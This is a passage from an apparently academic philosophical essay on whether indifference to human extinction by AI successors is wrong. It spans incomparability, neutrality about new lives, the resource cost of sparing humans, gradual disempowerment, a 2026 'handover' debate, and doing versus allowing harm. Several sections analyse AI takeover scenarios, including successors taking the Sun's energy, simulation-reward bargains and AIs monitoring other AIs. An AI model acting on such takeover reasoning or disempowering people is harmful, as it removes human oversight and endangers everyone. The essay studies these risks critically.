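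What he may do also depends on why the futures are hard to rank. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that besides being better, worse or equally good, two things can be "on a par". For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems to have been more creative than the other, but they hardly seem exactly equal. To show that they are still comparable, Chang imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. She thinks that such a small difference between neighbours cannot make one comparable with Mozart and the other not. Since the last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, she concludes that Michelangelo is too.

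The same reasoning applies to H and R. If we made the successors in R slightly worse off, again and again, their lives would eventually be miserable. H is plainly better than that future, so by Chang's reasoning it must be comparable with the original R, and Tom can justify choosing either. Other philosophers think such cases are vague. Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, there may be no fact about whether H is better than R. If so, it may also be vague which one Tom is justified in choosing.

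A person who is free to choose either option can switch repeatedly and end up with a plan they consider worse than their first. Tom might begin with a plan that gives humans ten star systems, switch to a plan with no humans, and later switch to one that gives them nine. He has no preference between the two plans in either switch, but he prefers ten star systems to nine. The usual replies are that he should stick to his decision, or at least admit that he has abandoned it. Unlike someone choosing a career, who can change their mind many times, Tom can't switch again once anyone carries out the plan with no humans.

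Another difficulty arises under risk. In a case adapted from Hare, only one of two AI designs would live peacefully with humans, and each is equally likely to be the peaceful one. Programme X builds the first design and comes with a small bonus, while programme Y builds the second without the bonus.

| | First design is the peaceful one | Second design is the peaceful one |
|---|---|---|
| Programme X | H+b | R+b |
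| Programme Y | R | H |

Ruth picks X at once. X offers an even chance of H+b or R+b, while Y offers an even chance of H or R. Every ranking in Tom's range therefore gives X the higher expected value. Hare cautiously concludes that Tom should "take the sugar", even though Tom might reason that he will not prefer what X gives him to what Y gives him, whichever design turns out to be peaceful. Choosing X does humans no harm here, because both programmes give them the same chance of survival.

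Philosophers have not settled whether Hare is right. Doody defends Hare's rule against the complaint that X is no better however things turn out. But he also shows that in other cases the rule requires people to choose options that can never turn out better than the alternative and might turn out worse.

A more general objection would leave Tom little room for his attitude. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) combines two principles. The first is that one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second is that a gamble is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. With a few modest assumptions, these principles rule out many kinds of gap in the moral ranking of outcomes. If Tom thinks there is no fact about which future is better, he must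 reject one of the principles or assumptions, or show that his gap is one they allow.

### Neutrality about adding people

Some people are untroubled by human extinction for a simpler reason, which is that future humans do not exist yet and nobody is deprived of anything by never being born. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan is that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality and finds it attractive himself. Most of us, he says, apply it to a wide range of lives. We think it bad to create someone who will suffer terribly, and perhaps good to create someone whose life will be superb, but we think that adding a person whose life falls between those extremes makes the world neither better nor worse.

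This cannot mean that the world with the extra person is exactly as good as the original. Suppose we add a fifth person to a world of four, and that person will have either 60 good years or 50. If both versions were exactly as good as the original world, they would be exactly as good as each other. But they contain the same five people, and the 60-year version is better for the fifth person and no worse for anyone else. So at most one level of wellbeing can leave the world equally good. If a whole range of levels is neutral, adding a person within that range must produce a world incommensurable with the original. A person who thinks this way about future humans resembles Tom more than Ruth, and a small bonus need not make them prefer R.

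Ruth would also have trouble applying this neutrality evenly, because she very much wants the artificial minds to exist. If she were neutral about all new lives, an empty universe would not trouble her, but it does. She could say that the successors' lives would be good enough to lie above the neutral range, while most human lives lie within it. That would explain why she cares about creating successors but not humans, but she would have to give up ranking H and R exactly equal.

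She would also face Broome's main objection. In world A, a man lives to eighty. World B adds a woman whose life falls within the neutral range, so B is not worse than A. World C contains the same people as B, but the man dies at sixty and the woman gains more than he loses, so C is better than B. It follows that C is not worse than A. Yet the only differences between A and C are that the man loses twenty years, which is bad, and that the woman exists, which is supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can cancel out bad things, as it does here, and good things too.

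Greedy neutrality has a disturbing result when applied to extinction. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates* describes views on which one population is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as well under every constant in a range. On a simple version, we score a population by subtracting the constant from each person's lifetime wellbeing and adding up the results. Suppose the range runs from 20 to 80 good years, and a massacre of 8 billion people takes 40 good years from each victim, a loss of 320 billion years in all. It also prevents the births of descendants who would each have had 60 good years. Each missing descendant counts as a further loss of 40 if the constant is 20, but as a gain of 20 if the constant is 80. In the second case, the gains outweigh the loss from the killing once there are more than 16 billion missing descendants, or about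 two generations at today's numbers. The massacre then scores worse under one constant and better under another, so the view does not imply that it made the world worse.

Broome reaches a similar conclusion about global warming, which will kill tens of millions of people but also change how many people are ever born. If neutrality is greedy, global warming is probably neutral overall. He finds this absurd and gives up the intuition of neutrality, at least as a claim about which worlds are better. Others defend it. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, denies that greediness is unacceptable and explains that two worlds are incommensurable when more than one preference between them is permissible. Qizilbash (2017) considers views on which a world with an extra person is on a par with a world without one, and argues that one such view can answer Broome's complaint that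 the neutral range is too wide.

Broome allows for a weaker kind of neutrality that concerns duties. A couple who choose not to have a child may be doing nothing wrong, even if having one would have made the world better. By the same reasoning, humanity might be entitled to stop having children even if H is better than R. Someone who believes this can condemn the massacre and can also prefer that humans survive, so they need not be indifferent.

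### Paying to keep the choice open

So far Ruth has been certain that the species' survival has no value. If she has any doubt, a small bonus may no longer be enough to decide her choice. Suppose she sees a 2% chance that survival is worth 1% of the successors' whole future. Its expected value is then 0.02% of that future, twice what the successors would lose by leaving humans 0.01% of all resources. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* favours a split like this partly as a hedge against moral error. It also points out that digital minds could create so much wealth that humans might find their tiny share at least 90% as desirable as having everything.

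Doubt can give Ruth a reason to keep humans even if the possible errors cancel out. Say she sees a 10% chance that human survival is worth 50 units, a 10% chance that it is worth −50, and an 80% chance that it is worth nothing. Its expected value is zero. If she lets humans go now, she gains and loses nothing, and if she gives up 4 units to keep them permanently, she expects to lose 4. But she could also give up 1 unit to keep them for a century while people study the question. If she learns that survival is worth 50, she can give up another 4 to keep humans permanently and gain 46. Otherwise she lets them go. A 10% chance of gaining 46 is worth 4.6, so waiting is worth 3.6 after subtracting the 1 unit for the century.

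Option value is economists' term for the benefit of being able to put off a decision. Keeping humans has option value because people can reverse that decision later, but they can't reverse a decision to let humans die out. This doesn't matter to Paul if he is certain that the world would be better without humans. If he has serious doubts, he should wait too.

Waiting is worthwhile only if someone can act on what they learn. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* raises this problem for the argument that we should prevent extinction now because humanity could always choose it later. People would be least likely to have the power or the will to make that choice in the futures where things have gone very badly. Ruth's century of study has a similar weakness, because once the successors are in charge, they will decide whether to act on its findings. If p is the chance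 that anyone will act on them, and humans otherwise disappear whatever the findings are, waiting is worthwhile only if 4.6p is greater than 1, so p must be above about 22%.

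## Whether humans would last in a world run by more capable beings

Torres predicts that successors with power over the world would get rid of humans, because humans would be useless to them and a burden to keep. Nobody can study such successors yet, but simple physics gives a rough idea of how large the burden would be, and so of how little the successors would have to care about humans to get rid of them.

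### What keeping humans would cost

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, nearly all of which misses the planets and escapes into space. The visions Torres criticises include Dyson spheres, swarms of solar collectors that would capture this energy. Humans need very little of it.

| | Power in watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | All of it |
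| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 parts in 10 billion |
| Humanity's energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 part in 19 trillion |
| Food for 8.3 billion people, at 100 watts each | 8 × 10¹¹ | 1 part in 460 trillion |

If successors used the Sun's entire output, leaving Earth its daylight would mean giving up only as much energy each year as the Sun emits in a seventieth of a second. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes a scenario in which humans receive 0.01% of all resources, a share about 220,000 times as large.

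Successors might also want Earth itself for building material, since it has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets. But they could instead use Mercury, which is uninhabited and closer to the Sun.

Keeping humans alive would take the largest share of the successors' resources at the beginning. Suppose the successors start out using as much energy as humanity does now, and their use doubles every year. After ten years humans would be using a thousandth as much energy as the successors, and after 44 years the successors would need the Sun's entire output. But if they were still on Earth in the thirteenth year, their machines would give off as much heat as the planet absorbs from sunlight, which would make it roughly fifty degrees Celsius hotter and kill nearly everyone. This could happen without any motive for removing humans, if the successors cared too little to move their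 machines into space.

### How much concern would be enough

Successors will keep humans if they care about humans more than about what they must give up to keep them. Imagine two successors that each control the Sun's whole output. One cares only about its own projects. The other devotes a billionth of its concern to letting humans live undisturbed. Someone could watch them for years without telling them apart. But Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's output, so the second would leave Earth its sunlight. The first would take the sunlight unless removing humans was more trouble than the sunlight was worth.

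A kind successor that wanted as much happiness as possible, no matter whose, could be tempted by even a tiny share of the Sun's energy. If a digital mind ran on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, humanity's present energy supply could run a trillion such minds, about 120 for each person alive.

Successors who were indifferent in Ruth's way would be less dangerous than this, provided they refused to trade living people's lives for a larger total. They wouldn't care whether the species continued, but they would care what living people wanted, and many people want children and grandchildren. Since sustaining humans would take so few resources, that wish alone would be reason enough to leave room for another generation, and each new generation could then want the same.

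Successors that supported humans would grow more slowly than rivals that did not, but once they used the whole Sun, the difference would be far too small for competition to eliminate them. A successor that gave up 4.5 ten-billionths of its size at every doubling would need about 1.5 billion doublings to fall to half the size of its rivals. If it gave up a tenth of its size each time, seven doublings would be enough. Competition would therefore be most dangerous for humans early on, when supporting them still took a large share of a successor's resources.

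### The argument over a little sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, addressed the question in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He was answering effective accelerationists who claimed that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky compared the sunlight that reaches Earth to $77.18 of the $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, which is the same tiny share. Arnault would not give someone $77.18 just because they asked, and Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence likewise would not spare Earth just because Earth's share of the sunlight is so small.

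The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that being rich is enough to make someone generous, but it leaves out what the money would buy. If $77.18 would save 8.3 billion lives, Arnault would surely pay. Yudkowsky could agree, and reply that Arnault would pay because he cares at least a little about other people, whereas a superintelligence might not care at all.

Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a superintelligence might well care enough about humans to let them survive. He reasoned that most people care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can do nothing for them, and that AIs might too. But he still thought an AI takeover could easily kill billions of people.

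A successor that cared slightly about humans might also care about the wrong thing. It could be satisfied with a few thousand people in an enclosure, or with a detailed recording and no people at all. It might redesign humans to be easier to please, much as people's fondness for dogs led them to breed wolves into pugs.

Perhaps humans could pay for their sunlight, but Yudkowsky compares this to raising $77 by selling Arnault a cookie. Even if Arnault would get $77 worth of pleasure from it, he won't pay that much when he can buy the same cookie elsewhere for less. Economists sometimes answer with the principle of comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, though the weaker party may not earn enough to live on. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors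 and lorries had taken over most of their work. Many of the remaining horses were kept because people liked them.

Some of Yudkowsky's critics have suggested a stranger bargain. A newly powerful AI couldn't rule out that somebody was testing it in a simulation and would reward it for sparing the humans. Sparing them would take so few resources that a 1% chance of a reward worth a millionth of the Sun's output would be worth about twenty times what the AI gave up. The AI would also have to consider testers who might reward it for doing the opposite, so the bargain protects humans only if friendly testers seem more likely.

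Law might protect humans better than trade would. Successors would probably want rules about property among themselves, and if some of them seized what humans owned, the others might worry that their own property would be next. History gives limited support to this hope. European settlers in many countries kept careful property laws for one another while taking land from the people who already lived there.

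A more recent version of the debate is about who would decide. *On Eating the Sun*, a post from January 2025, describes the Sun as the most "nutritious" thing nearby, because computers need mass and energy and the Sun contains most of the mass within four light years. A commenter replied that humans probably wouldn't dismantle the Sun if they remained in power, because in any even vaguely democratic system that respected human rights, many people would want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies and having children. This is plausible, but it assumes that people's votes would still count.

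### Losing influence without an enemy

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society through incremental progress in AI, even if no machines are hostile. Economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens.

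1. Firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper. A firm that refuses loses customers to its competitors.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy. Firms earn less from ordinary households and more from governments, other firms and the owners of AI, so they produce more of what those customers want.
3. Governments get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so they have less reason to keep the population healthy and educated. Once AI does the work of police and soldiers as well, rulers can ignore strikes and protests.
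4. AI produces most of what people read and watch, and keeps many of them company. Ideas that suit AI-run institutions can spread even if they are bad for people.
5. These changes reinforce one another. AI companies spend their wealth on influencing laws, the new laws give AI more to do, and people get used to it.

More capable beings could displace humans without anyone wanting that to happen. People may not even notice, because much of the change would look like better service. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. If he is right, people could do little to correct these systems.

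*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an economic decline that ends with people losing every paying job and being unable to afford what they need to survive. An AI company could outbid them for land and electricity without bearing them any ill will. Feeding them would still be easy. In an economy that used a thousand times as much energy as today's, a 0.1% levy would give everyone as much energy as they have now, but someone with the power to collect the levy would have to want to do so.

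*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming technological progress continues without interruption while humans lose their influence. Mass unemployment could bring bank failures, riots or a government that bans AI, and any of these might shut down the factories and power stations that AI needs. This is a good objection to the idea that gradual disempowerment is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues make the weaker claim that it could happen, and think people can prevent it by limiting AI's influence and strengthening their own.

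Another objection is that loyal AI assistants would warn people what was happening and help them resist. That might not be enough, because the danger comes partly from competition. Suppose two rival countries each have an honest AI adviser. Each adviser says, correctly, that a country with human generals will lose a war to one with machine generals. Both countries replace their generals, although both would have preferred an agreement to keep them. Honest advisers could help negotiate that agreement, but each country would also need a way to check that the other was complying.

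Who owns the machines may also matter. If a few thousand people kept control of the AI companies, most of humanity would lose its influence, but some humans would still have it. Those owners could be callous towards everyone else, but they would want their own families to survive, so terminal extinction would be less likely than if no human were in charge.

### How close being sidelined is to being extinct

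Warnings about AI often group extinction with sidelining. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would either wipe out humanity or leave it in "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A researcher who considered sidelining likely and extinction almost impossible would give the same answer as one who believed the reverse. The survey therefore does not directly support Torres's forecast, which requires extinction to be very likely once humans have lost control.

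How likely humans would be to survive depends on the period considered. If sidelined humans faced a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, they would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 0.005% chance of lasting ten thousand. People who run their own affairs can respond to dangers they see coming, whereas sidelined humans would have to rely on their rulers to respond. With attentive rulers, they might be safer than people are today. If their yearly risk were one in a million, they would have a 99% chance of lasting ten thousand years.

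A violent extinction would kill everyone alive, whereas people sidelined by more capable beings might be richer and healthier than anyone is now, but would lose self-government. Someone who thinks a good life consists of health, love and pleasure will see little harm in that loss. Others think people need to direct their own lives, and will consider it serious even if the rulers are kind.

Hardly anyone has ever had much control over humanity's collective future, though. A medieval peasant had no say in it but could still have a life worth living. Permanent sidelining would be new and troubling because nobody would have any say, and no reform or revolt could change that. This makes it worse than an ordinary dictatorship, which may fall, but not as bad as a massacre. Most people would rather live under a ruler they couldn't remove than have everyone they know killed.

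Sidelining and extinction are closer in badness if extinction happens because people freely stop having children. On a no-further-loss view, that kind of extinction need not involve anything bad, while people who are sidelined against their will are wronged. Torres, who leans towards this view, could therefore consistently think that some forms of sidelining are worse than some forms of extinction. Someone who thinks humanity's continued existence has great value in itself would say that even voluntary extinction is worse than sidelining. On either view, showing that sidelining is likely and bad doesn't show that extinction is likely and bad.

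### The dispute of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued publicly about sidelining humans, usually calling it "handover". They drew on *AI 2040*, which presents a hopeful picture of people giving power to virtuous AIs, and on Scott Alexander's exchange with Steven Pinker.

Part of that exchange was about whether anything could become capable enough to take charge. Pinker doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep growing. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his argument only requires each generation of AI to be more intelligent than the last until one surpasses humans. He adds that the AIs that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing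 sonnets and forecasting politics. Alexander has the stronger argument, since AI has improved at many different tasks at once. But his argument concerns only the successors' abilities, and a very capable being might protect humans or get rid of them.

Torres replied to *AI 2040* and Alexander in mid-October, complaining that advocates of AI rule haven't thought about how the transition would unfold when almost nobody wants it. These advocates may expect people to change their minds once they understand the promised paradise, but Torres finds that highly dubious. In the essay's title, Torres asks whether the singularity would foment war, which is a good question for anyone who expects a peaceful handover. Even if virtuous AIs would treat humans well once they ruled, a war over whether to let them rule could kill a great many people first.

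*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes the mood among people building AI in San Francisco. One of them, who works at a large AI lab, expected an AI to rule humanity permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he could see no way to stop superintelligence and no other place for humanity to go once it arrived. He thought this outcome much better than everyone dying, which was the possibility he feared most.

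Alexander's attitude is different. Based on a later essay, Teslo thinks Alexander would welcome the rule of a godlike AI, and let it decide where humanity should go, if people were convinced that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could ever establish that, which matters because a mistake might be impossible to correct. But wrongly trusting an AI with people's welfare is very different from not caring about their welfare.

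The lab worker is resigned to AI rule, while Alexander would welcome it under certain conditions. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks resignation is more common. The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, reports on a lecture in which he said that the industry largely accepts such a future because people feel it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He urged his audience to reject it.

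The dispute reached the heads of the AI companies on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, believe that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Starting from examples like self-driving cars, they argue that once an AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing deaths, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said of life-and-death decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

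Rival executives had already spoken out against handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and Castro reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei told Axios that letting AI govern was "a terrible idea", but he had a "mixed" view about letting it complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control. Castro adds that, in his view, those rivals haven't substantially changed what they are building.

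Amodei's distinction is sound for a single task, since a passenger in a driverless car hasn't given up the right to vote. It is harder to maintain when AI takes over thousands of tasks, because governing also consists of tasks, such as drafting laws, assessing taxes and advising ministers. If AI did all of them, ministers might still sign the documents without understanding them well enough to refuse. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, people lose influence this way without anyone deciding to let AI govern. Amodei partly allows for the problem, since he would accept limits on how autonomously AI is used to build the next generation of AI.

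Critics disagree about whether to believe Amodei's disavowal of handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds his answer consistent with everything he has said in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing, and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, that he supports handover. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. This is only one observer's estimate, and it concerns support for AI rule, not human extinction.

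Mowshowitz's main criticism is that none of the companies, however sincere their leaders, has a workable plan for building superintelligence and keeping humans in charge. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak has suggested using well-behaved AIs to monitor the others and keep dangerous ones from becoming too powerful, but he concedes that humans would lose control on the current path. The only alternative Mowshowitz considers at least as good as handover is not building superintelligence. If he is right, executives who reject handover are helping to bring it about, much as Torres claims that supporters of coexistence are helping to bring about extinction.

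People who are resigned to an outcome would react differently from people who approve of it if it could be avoided. Teslo, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, says that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. They would be relieved if governments enforced a permanent ban on superintelligence, but Alexander, who regards such a ban as a disaster, would not. The lab worker might well be relieved too, since he fears extinction more than anything else, but until someone stops him he is still building the technology that he thinks might cause it.

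## Whether letting extinction happen is as wrong as promoting it

An engineer who builds something he expects to end the human species is acting against humanity, however he feels about it. Ruth only hopes that other people will create artificial minds, while Paul gives talks in favour of extinction. To compare what they do, suppose Torres is right that the successors will kill everyone, though people could still prevent it.

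Ruth is indifferent only to whether the species continues, so she objects to the killing as strongly as anyone. If she still does nothing to stop it, she behaves like the billions of people who want humanity to survive and also do nothing. Anyone who thinks her inaction is as wrong as Paul's campaign must think their inaction is too.

### Killing and letting die

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) distinguished what people do from what they allow. In her main sense, people allow a harm when they could interrupt the events already leading to it but don't. Most of us allow people in distant countries to starve. Foot thinks there is surely something wrong with us for that, but she points out that we distinguish it, morally as well as legally, from sending them poisoned food. She explains the difference by separating negative duties not to injure people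 from positive duties to help them. Negative duties are usually stricter. For example, parents may not commit murder to get food for their starving children, although few duties to help are stronger than theirs. On this view, Paul breaches a negative duty if his talks help to get people killed, while Ruth breaches at most a positive one.

Foot did not think that letting someone die is always less serious than killing them. In her view, a man who lets his aged relatives starve to death murders them just as much as if he had poisoned them. Ruth would be in a similar position if she were a safety inspector whose job was to stop dangerous machines.

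Rachels (1975) argues in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He imagines two men who will each inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes into the bathroom planning to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head under if necessary. Rachels thinks Jones behaves no better than Smith, although Smith kills the boy and Jones only lets him die. He accepts that most real killings are worse than most real cases of letting die, but only because of other factors, such as the killer's motives.

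If Rachels is right, Ruth can't defend herself just by saying she did nothing. But Jones is much more like Paul than like Ruth, since he wants the boy dead and would kill him if he had to. Someone indifferent to the boy would be more like a lodger who has nothing to gain from his death, sees him drowning and carries on brushing her teeth. Her behaviour is appalling too, because she could save a child by bending down, but Rachels's two cases don't show that it is as bad as drowning him. Ruth cares about living people, so she would pull him out.

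The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* collects the main replies to Rachels. Scott Hill thinks the cases don't match, because Jones could have killed the boy or let him die, while Smith had no chance merely to let him die. Hill adds a case in which a man finds the boy already drowning and kills him anyway. That man seems worse than either Smith or Jones, and Hill thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. Frances Kamm thinks that if another death could bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones.

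Shelly Kagan objects to Rachels's assumption that if a factor matters at all, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. That would be true if each factor added or subtracted a fixed amount of wrongness, but factors may combine in other ways. If a gardener keeps two plants in a dark cupboard and waters only one, both will die, but that doesn't show that plants don't need water. Similarly, the difference between killing and letting die might disappear in Rachels's bathroom example, where both men act with malice, and still matter a great deal elsewhere. The objection doesn't prove that it does matter, and Kagan himself has argued that nobody can draw the distinction in a way that both fits our intuitions and has moral importance.

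Warren Quinn thinks the distinction is about how much it takes to justify an act. The police may enter your home without permission for reasons that would not be good enough for a neighbour, yet an unjustified police raid is at least as bad as an unjustified break-in by the neighbour. Similarly, killing may need a much stronger justification than letting die, even though the two can be equally bad when neither is justified. Smith and Jones have no justification, but Ruth may well have one, such as a sick child or a second job. Either could justify staying away from a campaign to save humanity, but could hardly justify joining Paul's campaign.

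Fiona Woollard tries to explain why harming people should be harder to justify than allowing harm. She argues that your body and belongings are really yours only if other people must not damage them without your agreement. But they would hardly be yours either if morality made you use them for others whenever somebody needed them more. People therefore need both protection from harm and permission to allow some harm. In 3:16 AM's interview *on doing and allowing harm*, she says that she has good reason to run a marathon for a life-saving charity, but that nobody can require her to justify not running it.

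This is a good defence of Ruth if stopping the successors would take years of her life, but a poor one if she only had to sign something. People also presumably have less permission to let harm happen when the harm is everyone's death. An engineer who builds the successors can't use this defence at all, since he would be destroying what belongs to other people. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), a review of Woollard's book, argues that her analysis also seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm.

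Removing a protection is harder to classify as causing harm or allowing it. If a firefighter sets up a net for someone jumping from a burning building and the jumper's enemy takes it away, most people would think the enemy killed him. But a man who cancels a donation that would have saved a village seems only to let the villagers die. Jeff McMahan suggests that the difference depends on who provided the protection, whether it was already working, and whether it needed their continued effort. By this test, a donor who stops paying for AI safety research allows harm, while a lobbyist who gets a working safety law repealed is more like the jumper's enemy, even if the lobbyist has nothing against humans and simply finds the law expensive.

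### How people react to acts and omissions

These arguments rely heavily on readers' reactions to imagined cases, and psychologists have measured such reactions. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave two stories to 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania. In one, John, a club tennis player, is about to play the champion Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that the house salad dressing contains cayenne pepper, to which Lendl is allergic. He either recommends the dressing or keeps quiet while Lendl orders it. In the other, a witness to a car accident protects the driver who caused it, either by lying to the police or by telling them nothing.

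In the tennis story, 37 students (65%) rated the silence as less immoral than the recommendation, and only one did the reverse. In the accident story, 39 (68%) rated silence as less immoral than lying, and nobody did the reverse. Students who rated the two differently separated them by an average of 28 points on a 100-point scale. Most of them explained that John played a smaller part in causing the illness when he kept quiet.

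In a second experiment, closer to Rachels's bathroom example, John was about to recommend the dressing when Lendl ordered it himself. Of the 33 students who thought John's intention was the same in both endings, 10 still judged recommending the dressing to be worse. Most of the others presumably agreed with Rachels.

Some people prefer to do nothing even when no bad intentions are involved. In another experiment, 48 people considered an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage and a treatment with a 15% chance of causing the same damage. In 13% of comparisons, they rated doing nothing above the safer treatment. When the experimenters swapped the risks, people rated the treatment, now the more dangerous option, above doing nothing in only 2% of comparisons.

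In these experiments each person saw both versions, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, showed each of 313 Americans only one ending of each story. People who read about a harmful act still rated it as more immoral than others rated a harmful omission, by slightly under half a standard deviation, and thought the harm was more intentional. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 results from 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The difference was larger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. There were some signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished, but the difference remained after most corrections for this.

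Spranca and colleagues call the pattern "omission bias" because they already accepted, from philosophers such as Jonathan Bennett and Peter Singer, that the distinction has no moral importance in itself. The experiments can't establish this, because they show only that many people draw the distinction, which might be a prejudice or reflect something real. Singer's suspicion that the distinction suits people who would rather not help others is a reason to be wary of it, but doesn't show that it is false.

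In the tennis story, John wants Lendl to fall ill whether he speaks or not, so he is malicious in both versions. Ruth and Paul differ in what they want as well as in what they do, and none of these experiments compares an indifferent bystander with a hostile campaigner. Colombo, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, suggests that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it is a rule of thumb that works well in ordinary cases and less well in unusual ones. If so, gut reactions are a poor guide to a case as unusual as extinction by artificial minds.

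### Building successors and expecting humans to die

Hugo is as indifferent to the survival of the species as Ruth, but he builds successors for a living and expects them to kill everyone. Unlike Paul, he doesn't want this to happen. According to the doctrine of double effect, which began in Catholic ethics, people may sometimes cause a harm that they foresee but don't intend, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose. The usual example compares a pilot who bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale with one who bombs a military target, knowing that just as many civilians will die nearby. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives four conditions for causing such a harm:

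1. The act is good, or at least not wrong, in itself.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a serious enough reason to accept the bad effect.

Michael Walzer adds that people must try to reduce the harm, even if they have to accept more risk or give up some of the benefit.

Hugo meets the first condition if there is nothing wrong with making minds. He meets the second too, since he would be just as pleased if humans survived. Whether he meets the third depends on his plan. If the successors need the land that people live on, he might insist that he wants only the land. Foot mocks this kind of excuse with a story about cavers trapped behind a fat man stuck in the exit. They dynamite him and say they wanted only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. Philosophers still disagree about when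 a harm is too close to a person's plan to count as a side effect.

Hugo plainly fails the fourth condition. The happiness of his successors would have to justify killing 8.3 billion people who never agreed to it, and hardly any supporter of the doctrine would accept that it does. He would also have to show that he couldn't have built the successors more slowly, more safely or somewhere else.

Foot's example of poisoned cooking oil suggests that Hugo may be no better than Paul. Merchants sell the oil knowing that it will kill people, and unemployed gravediggers hand out the same oil to get work. Only the gravediggers need the deaths, but both groups are murderers, and Foot points out that supporters of double effect needn't think either group less wicked. Hugo is like the merchants. The equating claim is hard to reject in the case of someone who knows that people will die and goes ahead without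 an adequate reason. But Hugo's conduct is so bad because of the act of building, which would be just as deadly if he loved humanity and regretted what he was doing.

The difference between Hugo and Paul affects what they may do only when there is a strong reason to accept the harm. Suppose an incurable disease is about to kill everyone. The last laboratory can finish the successors in time, but only with electricity that would otherwise keep some patients alive for a few more hours. A supporter of double effect might let Hugo take the electricity but forbid Paul to cut it off so that the patients die sooner.

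Foot herself rejected the doctrine. In one of her examples, a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process releases fumes that will kill another patient who can't be moved. His death is only a side effect, yet making the gas seems wrong. Foot concludes that what matters most is whether we injure someone to help others. Humans couldn't get out of the successors' way either, so on her view Hugo acts wrongly whatever he intends. T. M. Scanlon also thinks that an intention to harm doesn't make an otherwise permissible act wrong, though it can show what was wrong with the person's reasoning.

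### If only consequences count

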